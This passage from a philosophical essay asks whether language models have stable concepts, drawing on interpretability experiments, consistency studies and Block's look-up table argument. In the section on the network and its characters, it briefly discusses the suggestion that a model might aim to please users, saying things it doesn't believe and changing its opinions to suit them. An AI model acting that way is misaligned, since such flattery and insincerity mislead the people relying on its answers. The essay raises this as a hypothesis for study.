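The best example of tracking a changing world comes from a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed the colour of a disc in this internal record, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. But it seemed to rely less on the record near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules were enough by then.

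For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to zero after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first, the network memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle, and it scored each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ roughly as

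$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

with five different values of $k$. When $c$ is the right answer, every rotation comes out as a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer may do well for one value of $k$, but it does worse for others.

Large models have such mechanisms too, alongside many cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 estimated that the sum was around 92 and separately worked out that its last digit must be 5, and it combined these results to get 95. In other cases, a crude mechanism can override a sound one. Researchers found a part of a model that handled the logical form of arguments correctly, while other parts responded to how plausible the statements were. Given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, the model was less likely to accept that some apples are institutions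 than to accept an equally valid argument that apples are fruits.

A mechanism of this kind could be completely stable even if the model's answers varied, because it wouldn't always determine the answer. Disagreement between tasks would then be evidence of competition inside the model, and the inference in step 4 that the concept is missing would be mistaken.

A critic could reply that understanding belongs to the whole system. Beckmann and Queloz themselves compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A competent member who is always outvoted does not improve the committee's decisions. The objection is right about a mechanism that never affects the answer, but most mechanisms will affect some answers and not others, and researchers can measure their effect. In the experiment on modular addition, they disabled the part that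 computed rotations to see how well the network did by memory alone, and then disabled everything except that part. With a similar test on a larger model, researchers could estimate how often the sound mechanism determines its answers about, say, reptiles.

People also rely heavily on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have some understanding but don't deserve the trust that usually goes with it, because even after a long run of correct answers, we can't tell which mechanisms produced them.

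### One cause behind many answers

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes tacit knowledge, a notion the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990, as something that could be stable inside a model even when its answers are not. A system has tacit knowledge of a fact if a single internal cause lies behind all the answers that depend on that fact. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is should use the same internal structure to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A system that had memorised each sentence separately might give the same answers, but each would have a different cause.

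To tell these apart, a researcher can change the supposed cause. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited weights in the middle layers of GPT-J, an early open model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. In one case, the edited model placed the tower in Berlin and mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. In general, the model also gave the new answer to most rephrased questions, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would have changed its answer to only one phrasing of the question.

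Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because the internal pattern for a word such as "coffee" varies with context, so there is no shared property to trigger the same causal process each time. Budding answers that the patterns only need to be close enough for the network to process them in a similar way. This answer also applies to the similar worry that Suresh and colleagues raised about GPT-3's lack of a conceptual core.

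The evidence for a single cause is weaker than it first appears. Some edits failed to carry over to rephrased questions or disturbed other facts. Another group found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing those where the fact seemed to be stored, so the model may hold several copies of it. The evidence, which Budding calls preliminary, concerns facts about particular landmarks. Nobody used these edits to test whether feature lists and similarity ratings share a cause.

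Tacit knowledge still requires stability, since the cause has to be the same each time. But it allows the answers to vary, for instance if the model retrieves the right information about saws and then misuses the rating scale. A philosopher might still object that tacit knowledge isn't understanding. English speakers follow grammatical rules that they lack the concepts to state, and nobody would say they understand those rules. Budding mentions this difficulty and sets it aside. The best reply is probably that having a piece of information looks more like understanding the more kinds of reasoning the information is used in. A grammatical rule serves one purpose, whereas editing the fact about the Eiffel Tower also changed what the model said about nearby landmarks.

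### Proofs and tools

Some recent achievements are hard to explain unless models can use at least some concepts very reliably. In 2026, language models produced long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a model had used a term such as "prime" inconsistently within a proof, the checker would have rejected the steps that depended on the inconsistency.

Part of this stability came from outside the model. The definitions are written in Lean, and the checker rejects any step that misuses them, so the model can try again. But the checker doesn't suggest what to try, and a system with no steady grasp of the ideas would have almost no chance of finding a long proof by submitting steps until some were accepted.

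None of this shows that such a model has a coherent similarity structure for tools. Unlike mathematical terms, "tool" has no exact definition that everyone accepts. Contradictions are also unusually easy to detect in mathematics. Queloz suggests that models might learn to overcome inconsistencies in their training data by using the way truths fit together, at least in domains where they do. If so, models should become consistent about arithmetic sooner than about etiquette, where rules often conflict. The potemkin experiments found a difference of this kind, with DeepSeek-R1 classifying examples from game theory much more accurately than examples of psychological biases.

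Step 6, the conclusion that language models don't understand, is therefore too general. Instability in a model's concepts of tools could at most show that it doesn't understand tools. Someone could still deny that proving theorems takes understanding, but they would need a different argument, because they couldn't fault a correct proof for instability.

### Perfect consistency in a look-up table

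In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its makers have written down a sensible response to everything a person might say at each point in the conversation. If they copied all the replies from one well-informed person, the machine's feature lists, triplets and ratings would agree with one another as closely as that person's do. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and it seems equally clear that it doesn't understand what a saw is. If that is right, consistent answers are not sufficient for understanding, however many tasks they cover.

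Nobody could build the table, however. If a person had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need about $10^{60}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real system has to produce its answers with far less storage, and the easiest way is often to represent what the answers have in common. Consistency over a wide range of new questions is therefore evidence of understanding in real systems, although it doesn't guarantee it. For example, the network that learned modular addition was at first a look-up table for its training examples, and testing it on new sums revealed this.

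Some philosophers would reject Block's verdict. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever goes on inside. An interpretationist could accept that the table understands, or could say that "it looks up the answer" explains its behaviour better. The second option is more attractive, but it makes the answer depend on the table's inner workings again. The idea of tacit knowledge supports Block's verdict more directly. Each entry in the table is a separate cause, so changing the reply to one question about saws would leave all the other replies unchanged.

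### Consistent about the wrong thing

Real models can also be consistent without doing what a task requires. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) tested seven small models on a signalling game. The model receives two lists of ten objects and learns which object on each list belongs to a secret pair, such as "grapefruit" and "faucet". It must help a partner identify the pair by sending one of six descriptions of size. "About the size of a football" fits this pair best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but covers only 231, so it narrows down the possibilities more.

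The game allows an exact calculation of how much each description would help the partner. On a scale where the most informative choice scores 1, always choosing the best-fitting description scored 0.691 on average and choosing at random scored 0.459. Huynh worked out each model's preferred description in three ways, giving 21 combinations of model and scoring method. In all 21, the model's choices depended reliably on the objects. When the options were reordered, it picked the same description more often than its general preferences would explain. Yet 8 of the 21 could not be distinguished from random choice on how much they helped the partner, and 5 did worse than random at describing the pair. One version of Qwen3 8B had one of the four highest consistency scores but scored 0.481 for helping the partner.

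Something about the objects was affecting these choices, but it wasn't what the task was about, and Huynh doesn't know what it was. A model might, for instance, describe one object accurately and ignore the other. It would then be consistent and might know the sizes of things, but it would have misunderstood the game.

The result is limited to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and to questions about size, the only one of the study's four properties that produced consistent choices. With 125 items, a result that "could not be told apart from random" could still include a small real effect. There are no results from people yet. The eight included all six combinations from models without instruction training but only two of the fifteen from models with it, so the finding may have little bearing on the assistants people use. It does establish that a consistency score needs a separate measure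 of success.

### Knowledge without self-knowledge

Other researchers have used consistency to test a model's knowledge. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 ways. They measured consistency as the probability that two answers drawn at random would match. If 24 wordings produced one date and 8 produced another, the score would be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. GPT-4 had the highest average score, 70.5%. Across all models, answers were more consistent for more famous people (a correlation of 0.72).

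GPT-4 gave the right date of birth 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time for people about whom its answers were perfectly consistent. Jacomy and Borra argue that such a model can have knowledge in the philosopher's sense, which requires a true belief that isn't right merely by luck. They count anything the model asserts as a belief and take perfect consistency to rule out luck, so by this standard GPT-4 knew when Steve Jobs was born.

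Their data show why consistency can't rule out luck. Falcon-7B, a small open model, was perfectly consistent about 20 people but gave the right date for only one of them. That answer was surely lucky, even though all 32 wordings produced it. To rule out luck, a model's answers must stay the same when only the wording changes, and they must also change when the facts do. GPT-4's record on other people is therefore better evidence that it knew Jobs's birthday than its perfect score on Jobs.

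Jacomy and Borra also argue that models don't know what they know. They asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the singer Jon Micah Sumrall, who was born in October 1980, and got dates from 1977 to 1980, each stated without hesitation. When they asked whether it was certain of the date, it sometimes said yes and gave a wrong one, and sometimes said it couldn't provide one. Most often, it implied that it didn't know and gave a date anyway. They think training can't fix this, because a model's statements about its knowledge are outputs like any others and will be just as inconsistent.

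Unstable answers don't show that a model can't tell what it knows. People who can't remember a date can often reliably report that they have forgotten it, and a model could similarly be consistent about whether it knows a date while varying in which date it gives. Beckmann and Queloz cite work that found features inside models for how confident they are in their knowledge of a person, which is some evidence that models have a basis for such reports. Jacomy and Borra could fairly answer that the models they tested made little use of any such information, but they ran those tests in 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how well current models do.

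Self-knowledge matters less to step 5 than it might seem. A young child can understand a lot about dogs without being able to say which facts they know. But a system that tries to be consistent has to notice when its statements conflict, so it needs to keep track of at least what it has said.

### The network and its characters

Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval monk who believes that whales are fish. In that conversation, the model rates whales as very similar to cod. In another conversation, without the monk, it rates them as closer to cows. If we attribute both ratings to the model, its concept of a whale looks unstable. But a novelist who wrote the monk's lines would need to know both what whales are and what the monk believes they are. The model's network could likewise have one stable body of information about whales and use it to produce characters who think of whales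 differently.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes having internal representations from being disposed to act on them. It argues that language models largely meet the criteria of the main philosophical theories of representation, because their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, and sometimes mirror the structure of what they represent. Beliefs and desires also require fairly steady dispositions to pursue goals, but the paper finds the evidence for these inconclusive. In one study of a bargaining game, GPT-3's offers became more generous after it had played the other role, which might reflect a plan or just the influence of earlier text.

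They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. One of their two replies is that each conversation produces a separate agent. The agent that writes poetry on Monday needn't share the interests of the one that plays chess with a user on Tuesday. Applied to concepts, this reply would undermine much of the evidence for step 3, because researchers usually ask each question in a new conversation and so would have been comparing answers from different agents.

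This reply is too easy if anyone can use it to explain away any inconsistency. If every question creates a new agent, no agent ever answers two questions, and it makes no sense to call any of them coherent. The reply does predict that answers within one conversation will agree, but they might agree only because the model can see its earlier answers and repeat them. Jacomy and Borra started a new chat for each question to avoid this.

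Researchers could avoid this by copying a conversation. They would first establish a character, such as the monk, without asking about any test items, then give one copy of the conversation the feature questions, another the triplets and a third the ratings. If the results of these tasks agreed better across copies of the same conversation than across different characters, the characters would have conceptions of their own. This test uses Campbell and Fiske's comparison, with characters as the sources.

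Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that a model may have one stable goal behind its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user, and may say things it doesn't believe. This could explain why a model changes its opinions to suit different users. It is a less convincing explanation for similarity ratings, because few users care whether a model rates the similarity of a saw and a gecko as 2 or 4. To support it, researchers would need to find a stable representation inside the model that its answers don't match.

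Whether the network or the character matters more depends on why someone is asking. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned about whales can ignore the monk's mistakes. A patient who asks an assistant about a rash deals only with the character the conversation has produced. If that character calls the rash harmless when another would have sent the patient to a doctor, it doesn't help the patient that the network represents rashes the same way in both cases.
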